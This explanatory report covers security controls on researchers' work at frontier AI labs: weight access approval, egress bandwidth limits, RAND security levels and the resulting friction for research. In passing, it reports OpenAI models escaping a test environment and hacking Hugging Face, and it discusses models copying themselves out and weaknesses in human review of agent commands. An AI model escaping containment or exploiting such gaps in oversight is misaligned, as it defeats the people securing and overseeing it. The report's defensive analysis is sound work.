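# Security controls on researchers' work at frontier AI labs

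## How researchers work, and where security controls apply

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Their researchers work with material that competitors, criminals and governments want, so the labs restrict which files researchers can open, which servers their programs can contact, what they can install on a laptop, and whom they can talk to about a project. These restrictions protect the company but also cause delay, lost information, lost capability and extra work for researchers, which are together called friction.

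Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their security controls, and friction for researchers grew. Most public evidence comes from company statements or from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously. The companies have an interest in describing their security as strong, and the employees who talk often have a complaint.

The asset that the labs guard most closely is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) explains that a company cannot simply keep weights offline, since they are rarely useful unless they are on running, connected computers. The owner of a large cryptocurrency holding, by contrast, can keep the keys on a machine with no internet connection. Customers' requests have to reach the weights, and researchers need them on the research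 cluster, the linked computers used to train and test models. Anyone who develops new models from existing ones therefore needs some form of access to the weights.

### An ordinary experiment

In an invented but typical case, a researcher wants to know whether a model gets better at repairing software if it can run the program's tests while it works. No lab applies every control in exactly the form described below, but the general pattern is fairly clear. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a generic frontier lab, based on companies' published documents and on blog posts and talks by people close to them. Its baseline, which is an informed assumption about a typical lab and not a survey of real ones, includes limits on outgoing data, more than one approver for the most sensitive assets, lists of permitted programs, hardware keys for logging in,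 and networks divided into separate segments.

The researcher starts by loading a saved copy of the model's weights from storage, so the relevant control is permission to read that storage. Some people and automated programs have standing access, which means they hold the permission all the time. A stricter lab grants access for one task and then withdraws it. It may also require two-party authorization, which means one person's request takes effect only when a second person approves it. These controls delay researchers mostly by making them wait for approval. If the approver is asleep in another time zone, the experiment has to wait until the next day. Expiry dates cause a smaller but more irritating problem, because a grant that lapses on Saturday can halt a job that needs to reload its weights over the weekend.

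Machine-learning research relies on freely available code, and the researcher next wants a new library for running tests. A download begins with an outgoing request, so it falls under the rules on egress, meaning data or connections leaving a protected network. If the cluster is set to deny by default, it blocks every outbound connection that nobody has approved, and the installation fails. On the researcher's laptop, endpoint control, software that restricts or records what a staff device can do, can refuse to run any program missing from the company's list. The researcher can ask for an exception, use an older version that the company already holds, or write the missing piece from scratch. Rewriting probably takes the most time, and it doesn't appear in any queue of requests.

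With the software in place, the researcher builds a training environment. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to a score. The environment is the set of tasks, tools and simulated systems in which the model acts, in this case a few thousand broken programs, their tests and an editor. A lab may require a review before a new environment enters a shared training run, because a badly built one can teach the model to score well by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a freeze of roughly a month, beginning in April 2026, on all changes to the environments in its main training runs, after staff began producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. The company asked those responsible for existing environments to test and fix them during the freeze. The freeze was more for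 quality control than for defence against theft, but it restricted researchers in much the same way as a security control.

The researcher then submits the workload, a single job run on the cluster, such as a training run or an evaluation. The model will write and execute code that no person has read, so the job runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to other systems. Isolation can remove part of what the researcher wanted to study. If the model has no internet access, for example, the researcher cannot learn whether it would have looked up the right documentation. The lab may also refuse to start the job until its isolation meets a standard. When OpenAI raised its requirements in August 2026, its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said that for as long as the upgrade took, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads" (Business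 Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

Some of the waiting at this stage is for computing power rather than security. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026) reports that Andrew Dai left Google's AI lab because he concluded that he could not get enough computing power there for a project on image understanding. Current and former staff told the newspaper that access to chips shapes which projects people pursue and which leaders they align themselves with. Any claim that security slowed a piece of research has to take this shortage into account. Security reviews can also make the shortage worse for a team, which may lose its reserved computing hours to someone else while it waits.

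The finished run leaves logs: scores over time, error messages, and transcripts of what the model tried. Moving them from the cluster to a charting tool is egress again. A lab might let the summary numbers leave but keep the transcripts inside, where the researcher reads them with poorer tools or does not read them. An egress bandwidth limit, which caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights, is less of an obstacle because logs are usually far smaller than weights. Security staff find log traffic hard to restrict because nearly every job needs it. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI reduced its clusters' connections in the summer of 2026 but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. OpenAI's testing then found weaknesses in almost all of those services, and in October the company said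 that it would train its most advanced models with no internet access.

Finally, the researcher wants to discuss an odd result with a colleague. Under what OpenAI calls information tenting, only cleared staff may see or discuss a project. Futurism, citing the Financial Times, reports that a shrinking number of employees have access to sensitive information and that they may discuss it only in certain spaces. The researcher therefore has to find out whether a colleague is cleared before asking for help. The loss from this restriction is hard to measure, because the person who would have recognised the bug never hears about it.

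Working with partners outside the company involves more paperwork. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* require suppliers to review and approve each request for access to systems that store OpenAI's data, audit that access at least quarterly, and cancel a departing worker's credentials within one business day. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) discusses non-disclosure agreements, agreed rules of engagement and on-site physical safeguards for outside evaluators. It also notes that AI companies may have few people who know how to set up such safeguards, and that those people may have no time. The researcher's collaboration then has to wait until a colleague in another department is available.

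### The thief, the insider and the model

Security controls on researchers' work address three threats. An outsider may break in to copy model weights or research secrets. An insider may use their legitimate access to steal, leak or damage what they can reach, which is known as insider risk. The model itself may also act against the lab's wishes while it runs on the lab's computers.

Frontier labs have worried about theft for years, but they began to treat their own models as a threat more recently, at least in their practical security planning. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that besides the "usual" theft of weights and intellectual property, it now had to contend with its own models hacking out of its systems and with people using AI models against it. The people in that last group are still outside thieves, with better tools. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its public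 safety goals, puts the theft and sabotage of models under "security" and harm that models cause on their own under "alignment". The two overlap on a research cluster, where the same network rule may have to stop both a thief and a model in training.

Writers disagree about which threat deserves the most attention. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) concentrates on insiders and rogue models. It mentions outsiders only in a footnote, on the grounds that a model used internally is probably no easier to steal than one already available to the public. This implies that internal use adds little to the risk of theft, but that risk may already be large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. It also says that AI data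 centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. RAND, an American research institute, has graded protections for model weights by the strength of the attacker they should stop.

A control built for one of these threats can be nearly useless against another. A hardware key stops a thief who has only a password, but not an insider, who has their own key. Two-party authorization works well against a lone insider or a thief with one stolen account. It does much less against a model in a running job, because once the experiment is approved, the model can use the experiment's permissions without making a request of its own. A sandbox restricts the model but doesn't stop a researcher from reading the weights directly from storage.

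Egress rules apply to the widest range of threats, because a thief, an insider and a model would all have to send data out to steal a copy over the network. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that a rogue person or model could also poison training data or corrupt the code that evaluates later models. Egress rules can't prevent this, because nothing leaves the network. Ideas can also leak by routes that weights do not. In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed their work and took details of the company's designs. The intruder never reached the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models, according to anonymous accounts given to The New York Times and reported in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), so better protection for the weights would not have prevented the theft.

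AI agents that do research are also hard to secure because a lab can run thousands of them at once. A company can hold millions of outside users to a few fixed, automatic limits because those users need very little access. Engineers need much more, so companies rely on human judgement, such as a colleague who reviews the code or approves the command, and on the threat of dismissal or prosecution. A research agent needs access more like an engineer's, but people cannot approve the actions of thousands of agents, and nobody can fire or prosecute one. Fixed limits can be applied to that many agents, but they remove some of the access that makes the agents useful.

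### OpenAI's research infrastructure in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) describes how the company combined access approval, weight storage and egress rules. OpenAI ran its research clusters on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Storage for sensitive weights connected to the research environment through private links, which reduced its exposure to the internet. Researchers requested access to the weights through AccessManager, an internal service that sent each request to the approvers named in company policy for that resource. Access to weights required approval from more than one person, though policies for other resources could be less strict. Grants for sensitive resources expired after a set period unless renewed.

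OpenAI had also connected GPT-4, then one of its leading models, to AccessManager. When a researcher searched for a resource, GPT-4 suggested a role that would grant access to it, and people checked the suggestions. The aim was to steer researchers towards narrow permissions and away from the broad, generic roles they otherwise relied on.

Approval gave a researcher access to the weights but no way to send them elsewhere. The cluster blocked outbound connections except to specific destinations that OpenAI had listed in advance. Other rules limited workloads' privileges, and some higher-risk tasks ran inside an extra layer of isolation. The network restrictions reduced the harm a careless approval could do, and limiting how many accounts could read the weights reduced the harm from a gap in the list of destinations. OpenAI also used detection systems but withheld their details.

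OpenAI called exceptions to its security rules vital in some cases, provided that "compensating controls", meaning substitute safeguards, made up for the relaxed rule. It did not state who decided on exceptions, how many it granted or how long researchers waited for approval. The description is therefore decent evidence of how the controls were designed, but weak evidence of how strictly OpenAI enforced them or how much they burdened anyone. The threat model also reflects when it was written. It covers theft, unauthorized release and compromised staff accounts, but does not mention a model that might try to escape.

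In July 2026 OpenAI models under test left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reviewed its research workloads one by one to decide which could resume, and demanded stronger sandboxes and reduced standing privileges, all at "great cost and delays to frontier research". By November OpenAI was describing clusters that it had cut off from the internet entirely, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that sandboxing alone cannot contain highly capable models. OpenAI had already proposed offline operation for its most sensitive workloads in May 2024, though it objected to the word "airgap" as underspecified, because somebody always needs a connection to manage the machines.

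OpenAI described its deny-by-default policy two years before the Hugging Face incident. Readers can learn little from such a written rule without knowing which services are exempt from it and how well the company has tested them. The same caution applies to any lab's published list of controls.

### Why researchers feel the controls sharply

A list of approved connections suits work that uses the same connections each time. A payroll system, for example, contacts the same few servers every month, so they only need to be approved once. Research jobs change from week to week, and OpenAI named this variety as the particular difficulty of securing research infrastructure. Each new idea can require a new library or data source, and therefore another approval request.

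Researchers also share access to models, code and tools, and they often modify the tools. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, a forum post from the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, noted that the GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some need for access to the models. In a later Reuters investigation, published by The Indian Express as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, five people familiar with the company's practices said that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects. Three of them said that employees often modified internal tools, including sandboxes, for their own work, and that the changes were not always tested for security problems. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict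 controls, that the shared repository does not contain model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

Loose controls let researchers fix problems quickly. A researcher who finds a fault in a shared tool can repair it the same afternoon for everyone who uses it. Once changes need a security review, the researcher has to send a request to another team, and everyone who uses the tool waits for the fix.

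The field also inherited a culture from universities, where scientists discuss unfinished work openly because that is how they find mistakes. Former Google staff told the Los Angeles Times that their lab once offered almost academic freedom, with better pay. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because they expect it to produce breakthroughs. Researchers who joined for that openness may feel that information tenting changes the job itself.

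Researchers as a group do not oppose the controls. The OpenAI employees described in The Indian Express had complained for years that security was too lax, and after talks with management, some believed that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The timing of a control may matter as much as its strictness. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to chief information security officers, argues that a control hurts productivity much more when a lab forces it on engineers in an emergency than when the lab prepares for it early. The post gives no measurements, but OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is consistent with its argument. The company stopped the workloads first and built much of what they needed to restart afterwards.

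## RAND's security levels for model weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND proposed a scale for security from Security Level 1 (SL1) to Security Level 5 (SL5). It defines each level by the kind of attacker that a system at that level can probably keep out. RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures a lab would need. Each benchmark includes everything from the levels below it. The last column of the table gives one example from each benchmark.

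| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example of a measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | A second login step for sensitive accounts |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Use of the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
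| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, which are ways to reach or copy the weights. They fall into nine categories and range from password guessing and bribery to a military takeover. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and gathered their estimates of how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. In an example from RAND's press release, an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state might have more than an 80 percent chance. RAND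 generally assigned a measure to the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the vector it guards against.

These estimates are rounded and based on expert opinion. The experts agreed far more about criminals and amateurs than about states, so the lower levels have a firmer basis than SL4 and SL5.

RAND offered the benchmarks as guidance for security teams and stressed that they are not a compliance regime, so they do not show what any lab has done. RAND wrote in 2024 that frontier labs had not yet comprehensively adopted its most urgent measures, but it did not grade individual companies. In a Financial Times story, two unnamed people put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to a Reuters account published in Daily Sabah as *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not verify the story, and neither company immediately responded.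 Even if the rating is right, it does not show which SL3 measures either lab uses or how much friction they cause.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

Four of RAND's urgent recommendations directly affect researchers' access. RAND advised labs to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, authorize fewer people to access the weights, harden the software through which people use them, and run an insider threat programme. RAND judged that labs could complete most of its urgent measures within about a year if they prioritized them. In the press release, RAND said that all of them were feasible in that time.

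Researchers copy weights for ordinary reasons, such as running a model on a separate server. Under the SL2 benchmark, every copy needs the same protection as the original, and the lab must either block improper copies or regularly search its network for them. A thief needs only the worst-protected copy, so one forgotten server can defeat the lab's other protections. Researchers can therefore no longer store a saved model on whichever machine is free.

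The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a lab cannot secure its weights without cutting that number aggressively, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. At a lab with several hundred researchers, a cut to the low tens would leave most of them without direct access.

RAND's way of easing this conflict is a hardened interface, which is software that runs or fine-tunes the model at a researcher's request and returns the result while the weights stay where they are. Most work with a model does not require unrestricted access to the weights, so many people can use the model this way while very few are able to copy it. This probably suits testing and fine-tuning well. It suits research on a model's internal workings less well, because a researcher who wants to read or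 alter particular weights may need a function that the interface's designers did not anticipate, and then has to ask another team to build it.

The insider-threat programme first appears at SL3. RAND warns that SL2 does not address insiders, even though they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, staff should also know that the lab monitors their interactions with the weights, and SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. RAND notes that much insider risk comes from people who make mistakes without meaning harm. A lab can therefore restrict its researchers without suspecting any of them of theft.

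These measures protect weights much better than ideas. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so a lab has some chance of noticing when someone moves them, but an engineer can simply remember a model's design. In a companion report on algorithmic insights (the techniques and know-how behind AI progress), RAND observes that such knowledge is far harder to contain because it sits in code, documents, messages and people's expertise. To protect it to the same degree, a lab would have to rely on measures such as OpenAI's information tenting.

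### Security Level 3 in a working day

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, expands its advice on the middle of the scale. It proposes 262 controls against organized cybercrime and insider threats, adapted from Special Publication 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that a lab could introduce them in stages within six to twelve months. That period is the time needed to introduce the controls, not an estimate of the research time lost to them.

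The 2024 benchmark for SL3 added about 40 entries to those from SL1 and SL2. The increase to 262 probably reflects finer detail more than stricter demands, since NIST's catalogue splits security into small requirements that a lab can check individually. The range of attacks seems to have changed little. In 2024 the experts considered eight of the 38 attack vectors infeasible for anyone below the leading state groups, leaving 30 for SL3 to address, although the 2026 list may not match those 30 item by item.

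The examples that follow come from the 2024 benchmarks for SL2 and SL3, and a lab at SL3 would need all of them.

Laptops may not hold weights, so stealing one does not give a thief the model. A device must have monitoring software before it can join the internal network, and it loses access if its owner doesn't install security updates in time. RAND suggests a deadline of seven days for personal devices and 21 for production systems. The deadline closes known security holes before attackers can use them, but installing an update may require a restart at a bad moment.

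Hardware keys, which guard against stolen passwords, are likely to cause the most frequent interruptions. RAND wants researchers to confirm their identity with a physical key for every sensitive interaction, or at least whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last confirmation. Sensitive interactions include direct access to the weights, any code that can reach them, and any code or settings that affect the system's security. Taken literally, the 60-second example would require a researcher to use the key dozens of times in an afternoon spent on the code that loads a model. A ten-minute interval would irritate researchers much less but give an intruder at an unlocked machine more time.

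The rule on removable media depends mainly on training. The lab teaches staff never to plug an untrusted cable or device into a work machine, because some that look harmless can give an attacker control of the machine. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that can do this. The rule covers only untrusted devices, so a lab could still issue its own drives. At SL3, the lab also has its premises routinely swept for unauthorized devices.

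Access reviews reduce standing access. Security staff track which people, devices and programs can reach which resources, and they frequently remove permissions that are no longer needed, so a thief who takes over an account can reach less. The drawback is that researchers who return to an old project have to request access again.

SL3 adds security reviews and requires approval from at least two people, so that nobody can take the most sensitive actions alone. RAND also wants labs to enforce their security policies in code and not rely on staff to follow them. The system then refuses a request until it has been approved, even if a colleague would allow it sooner. Code that touches the weights should use as little outside code as possible, and only well-established, highly trusted packages. This keeps tampered packages away from the weights, but it also prevents researchers from using new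 libraries in that code.

At SL3, the 2024 benchmarks are less strict about outbound traffic than about other controls. A lab must encrypt weights before sending them over a public network, and it should have automated systems that look for unusual activity. The benchmarks don't call for a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the weight store until SL4, although Anthropic's ASL-3 measures already include an egress bandwidth limit.

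### The cost of SL4 and SL5

RAND discusses lost productivity mostly at the highest security levels, and its 2024 account is qualitative. It expects SL4 to require "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency than previous levels". Leading state groups may know of software flaws nobody else has found, so a lab cannot rely on ordinary software to keep them out. The lab has to shrink the part of its system that an attacker could reach until its staff can examine all of it, often by hand.

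RAND wants researchers limited to a strict list of permitted applications, especially in sandboxes. This would probably hinder experiments with AI agents most, since the list would also limit the agents' tools. RAND also recommends that an SL4 lab put preventing leaks above its other goals and give its security team the authority to refuse compromises, so a research lead with a deadline would have little chance of overruling the team.

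SL5 is much stricter. Except in production use, the weights stay on a network isolated from the outside world, and even people allowed into the room could not take large amounts of data out of it. Everyone works under supervision. Staff may not plug in an outside device to diagnose a fault, even a critical one in production. The lab writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable supplier. This last restriction could be the most burdensome, because AI research depends on freely available code.

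In 2024 RAND said that no lab could yet reach SL5 and that some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop and deploy. It advised labs to start early on measures such as completely isolated networks for training and research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies could now use proven technology to build SL5 facilities that only run finished models. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many other uses. Research needs software that changes constantly, so these facilities do little to protect models still in development.

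RAND's experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would substantially harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Their views ranged from thinking that the SL3 benchmark was enough against every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. On either of these views, a lab would gain little from SL5. The case for SL5 depends on a middle position, in which the most capable states can defeat SL3 but would struggle against much stronger security.

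RAND describes a "heated debate" about limiting how fast data can leave systems with access to the weights. Supporters considered such limits extremely useful and almost painless for legitimate users, while opponents considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. A lab could settle the factual part of this disagreement for itself by comparing its researchers' normal outgoing traffic with the size of the weights.

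### Google DeepMind and the cost of acting alone

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) links RAND's levels to what a model can do. The first version came out in May 2024 and the current one, version 3.1, on April 17, 2026. The framework defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For each one, it recommends a minimum security level for the whole frontier AI field.

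Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+", its own addition to RAND's scale, for models that give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. This level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals to SL2, which may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks on people with sensitive access, and sandboxes for untrusted inputs. SL3 applies once a model has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond its historical rate. SL4, the tightest of these levels, applies once a model can do all the work of any Google research team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

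Google DeepMind adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the benchmarks, so committing to SL3 in its framework does not commit it to hardware keys, searches for stray copies or any other measure on RAND's list. The company acknowledges that RAND did not design the scale for cases where a model tries to copy itself out of the lab, but uses it for them because nothing better exists.

The framework lists "costs to innovation" as a reason against stronger security. Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal models that help with cyberattacks. But it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, so it considers security above SL2+ probably unwarranted for these models. For models that accelerate research, it argues that the acceleration will come from whole systems and workflows, so the weights alone are worth less to a thief. It recommends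 exceptional security only for full automation of research, even though the cost may be substantial.

Even then, Google DeepMind says that the field as a whole must take on SL4, and that its security recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless every frontier developer follows them. If a rival leaves an equally capable model poorly protected, a thief can steal that one, and the careful lab has slowed its own research for little public benefit. This reasoning is sound when several labs have similar models, but much weaker for a lab with a clear lead, because a thief then has no substitute to steal.

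The framework also allows Google DeepMind to accept a lower security level than the framework recommends if the company's security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. If every lab used that test, all could settle at the standard of the least careful lab, and none would have a reason to be the first to accept the extra friction of tighter security. Google DeepMind says its actual security may often exceed the recommended minimum, but outsiders have little means of checking. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes Security Level 2+ as an improvement but criticizes the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with limited external accountability.

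## Anthropic's limits on copying model weights

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. The standard covers both customers who seek help making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and theft of the model's weights, since a thief could run the model without the filters that customers face. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 needed these protections, but it could not rule that out and wanted to try them before a later model clearly required them.

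Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is the fullest public account of the security controls. The company reports more than 100 new controls but explains only four in detail. It also reports that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or closely related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range it had expected to need. The account is Anthropic's own, and it contains no measurements of the time researchers lost to the controls.

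### Requesting access to the weights

An Anthropic employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key and write a justification. A second person must then authorize the request, and the permission expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic discussed this kind of two-party authorization in *Frontier Model Security* (2023), and the ASL-3 system automates it. Fewer people hold access at any moment, so security staff have fewer accounts to watch. Anthropic cut standing access further in 2026.

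The written justification is probably harder to provide for exploratory research than for routine work. An engineer moving a finished model to new servers can explain the job in a sentence, but a researcher who wants to look inside a model because its behaviour seems odd has a less definite reason to give, and an approver from another team has little basis for judging the request.

Approvers can also stop paying attention. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described how employees review commands before Claude Code, its programming agent, runs them. The company judged that this review was weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because reviewers almost never see anything malicious. Similarly, an approver who has seen a hundred legitimate requests for weights in a row could easily approve the next one without checking it carefully. Requests for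 weights are presumably rarer and more serious than Claude Code's commands, though, so approvers may take more care over them.

A lab can avoid some of these requests with tools like RAND's hardened interface. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still lists plans from October 2024 that include "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights". According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), in February 2026 the company considered a much broader long-range security project, a pilot in which all work with its models, including internal research and training, would go through an API (an interface through which programs send requests to a model). By April, it had selected two other projects. Such an API would have removed most reasons to request the weights, but it would have had the hardened interface's drawback for unusual research.

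By February 2026 Anthropic had also listed several narrower rules. Accounts with special privileges on its cloud systems must reauthenticate every hour. Only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems containing weights. Sensitive systems refuse requests from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. A travelling researcher therefore needs a company laptop and, presumably, a connection through the company's own network. These rules interrupt work briefly and predictably, so they are easier to plan around than waiting for a colleague's approval.

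### Programs on staff devices and changes to code

Anthropic's staff devices run only programs on an approved list, or allowlist. Allowlists usually identify a program by its publisher's digital signature or by a fingerprint calculated from the file. The fingerprint changes whenever a programmer alters and rebuilds the program, so a strict allowlist is awkward for people who build their own tools. They may need a trusted way to sign their programs, or may have to build and run them on a server.

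Researchers who mostly write short scripts should notice the allowlist less. The Python program runs their Python scripts, so once security staff have approved Python, a new script normally needs no approval of its own. This avoids delays to everyday research but also lets some harmful code through, and Anthropic claims only that the allowlist and its monitoring software together block "less sophisticated malware". Researchers who want a new debugger, editor or other compiled tool on their laptops are the most likely to wait. Anthropic's 2024 plans called for a strict approval process for any software that needs local installation, but gave no target for how long approval should take.

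Change management, the review of changes to shared code, affects researchers differently depending on which code they touch. For repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes and a digital signature on every change. Named teams own the most critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes, such as minor updates to something a person has already approved, to save time. Anthropic says these measures do not significantly slow its engineers. It has an obvious reason to say so and gives no figures, but the claim is plausible for small changes, where most of the delay comes from waiting for a reviewer.

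Much research code does not go through this process. In the risk report, Anthropic said that human review covered "some research code" and the large majority of nontrivial code used directly to develop models or run its infrastructure. A researcher who writes a one-off analysis may never need a reviewer, but an experiment that requires a change to shared training code has to wait for review. Automated tests do some of the checking without adding to the wait. For example, one kind confirms that a change has not allowed network traffic between two machines that should not exchange it.

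None of these controls was complete in May 2025. Anthropic acknowledged exceptions and workarounds, and planned to reduce their number and track how quickly staff resolved them. It did not say who could grant an exception, how many existed, or whether researchers held them, so outsiders cannot tell whether researchers accepted the controls because they interfered little with their work or because the most burdened teams had exceptions.

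### The arithmetic of a bandwidth limit

Anthropic described most of its controls as standard practice at security-conscious organizations, but said the egress bandwidth limit was more specific to protecting weights. Because the weights are so large, the limit forces a thief either to wait a long time or to send an unusual amount of traffic, which security systems can detect and block. Anthropic called its first version of the limit preliminary. It hoped eventually to set the rate so low that copying a whole model before being caught would be very difficult, even for a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems.

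Engineers measure file sizes in bytes and network speeds in bits per second. A byte is eight bits, so the time a transfer takes is the file's size in bytes times eight, divided by the network speed. A model of 1 terabyte (a trillion bytes) is 8 trillion bits, which takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, to send out at 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second.

The table uses assumed sizes and speeds to show the effect of a limit. The times also assume that a transfer runs at full speed without interruption. Anthropic's account gives no figure for its limit.

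| Data leaving the network | 10 gigabits a second | 10 megabits a second | 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-terabyte model | 40 minutes | 28 days | 278 days |
| 1-terabyte model | 13 minutes | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| The 1-terabyte model compressed to 250 gigabytes | 3 minutes | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 50 gigabytes of logs | 40 seconds | 11 hours | 4.6 days |

The limit works only if someone notices the transfer before it finishes. Suppose security staff need five days to spot an unusual flow of data and stop it. At 10 megabits a second, a thief would have copied a little over half of the 1-terabyte model by then, and an incomplete set of weights is far less useful than a complete one. At 10 gigabits a second, the thief would have copied the whole model in less than 15 minutes.

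The limit makes researchers wait longer for the data they export. Without it, 50 gigabytes of logs can be exported in a few minutes. At 10 megabits per second, an export started at nine in the evening finishes at about eight the next morning. That is tolerable if the export can run overnight and nothing goes wrong, but if it left out a column, correcting it takes another night. At 1 megabit per second, the same export takes more than four days.

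The protection also depends on whether each person has a separate limit or everyone shares one. If 200 researchers can each send 10 megabits a second, their combined limit is 2 gigabits a second, and a thief who could use all of it would copy the 1-terabyte model in about 67 minutes. A single shared limit of 10 megabits a second would prevent this, but the whole lab could then send only 108 gigabytes a day. Two researchers exporting 50 gigabytes of logs each would use almost all of that.

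RAND's experts may have disagreed so sharply about such limits because they assumed different amounts of ordinary traffic would share the restricted route. Anthropic reports that introducing the limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Researchers presumably had to do some of that work by explaining transfers that nobody had previously asked about.

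### Smaller models and separate routes for logs

A bandwidth limit protects small models less well because their files take less time to copy. Compression shortens the copying time too. Engineers can store each of a model's numbers in fewer bits, such as four instead of 16, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size but usually reduces the model's quality somewhat. At 10 megabits a second, the compressed copy in the table would finish transferring in 2.3 days, well before security staff in the five-day example would react. A lab could restore the original 9.3 days by lowering its limit to 2.5 megabits a second, but the researcher's log export would then take almost two days.

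A thief would normally have to make the compressed copy inside the protected network, where monitoring might detect it. But labs often keep compressed versions because they are cheaper to run, and a thief could look for one of those. The problem is worse for smaller models. A 200-gigabyte model compressed to a quarter of its size is 50 gigabytes, the same size as the log export, so no limit based on volume alone can block one and allow the other. A lab that trains small experimental models alongside its largest one therefore needs other protection for the small ones, or has to accept that they are easier to steal.

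The limit hinders researchers much less if logs and weights leave by different routes. For example, each job can write its logs to separate storage on a part of the network that cannot read the weights. A gateway program inspects whatever passes between the two parts, accepts only the expected kinds of data, such as scores, error messages and transcripts, and limits how much each job can send. Researchers can then export from the log storage at an ordinary speed, while the strict limit stays on the systems that hold the weights.

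The gateway has to be strict because weights are only numbers, and a thief could try to send them out labelled as something else. One clue is unusual volume, such as 200 gigabytes of logs from an evaluation that normally produces 2. Another is how much the data shrinks under lossless compression. Text logs are repetitive and often shrink to a tenth of their size, while weights shrink much less. Compression also helps honest researchers send data out faster. If the 50 gigabytes of logs shrink to 5, they take a little over an hour to send at 10 megabits per second.

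These checks work worst for researchers who study a model's internal workings. They collect activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text, and activations look a lot like weights to a program that checks only size and repetitiveness. Activations are also bulky. Recording 8,192 two-byte numbers for each of 10 million pieces of text produces about 164 gigabytes from a single layer of the model, which would take 36 hours to export at 10 megabits per second. These researchers would do better with analysis tools inside the protected network, so that only charts and summary tables have to leave. A lab could also temporarily raise the limit for a particular export after a second person approves it, although that brings back the wait for an approver.

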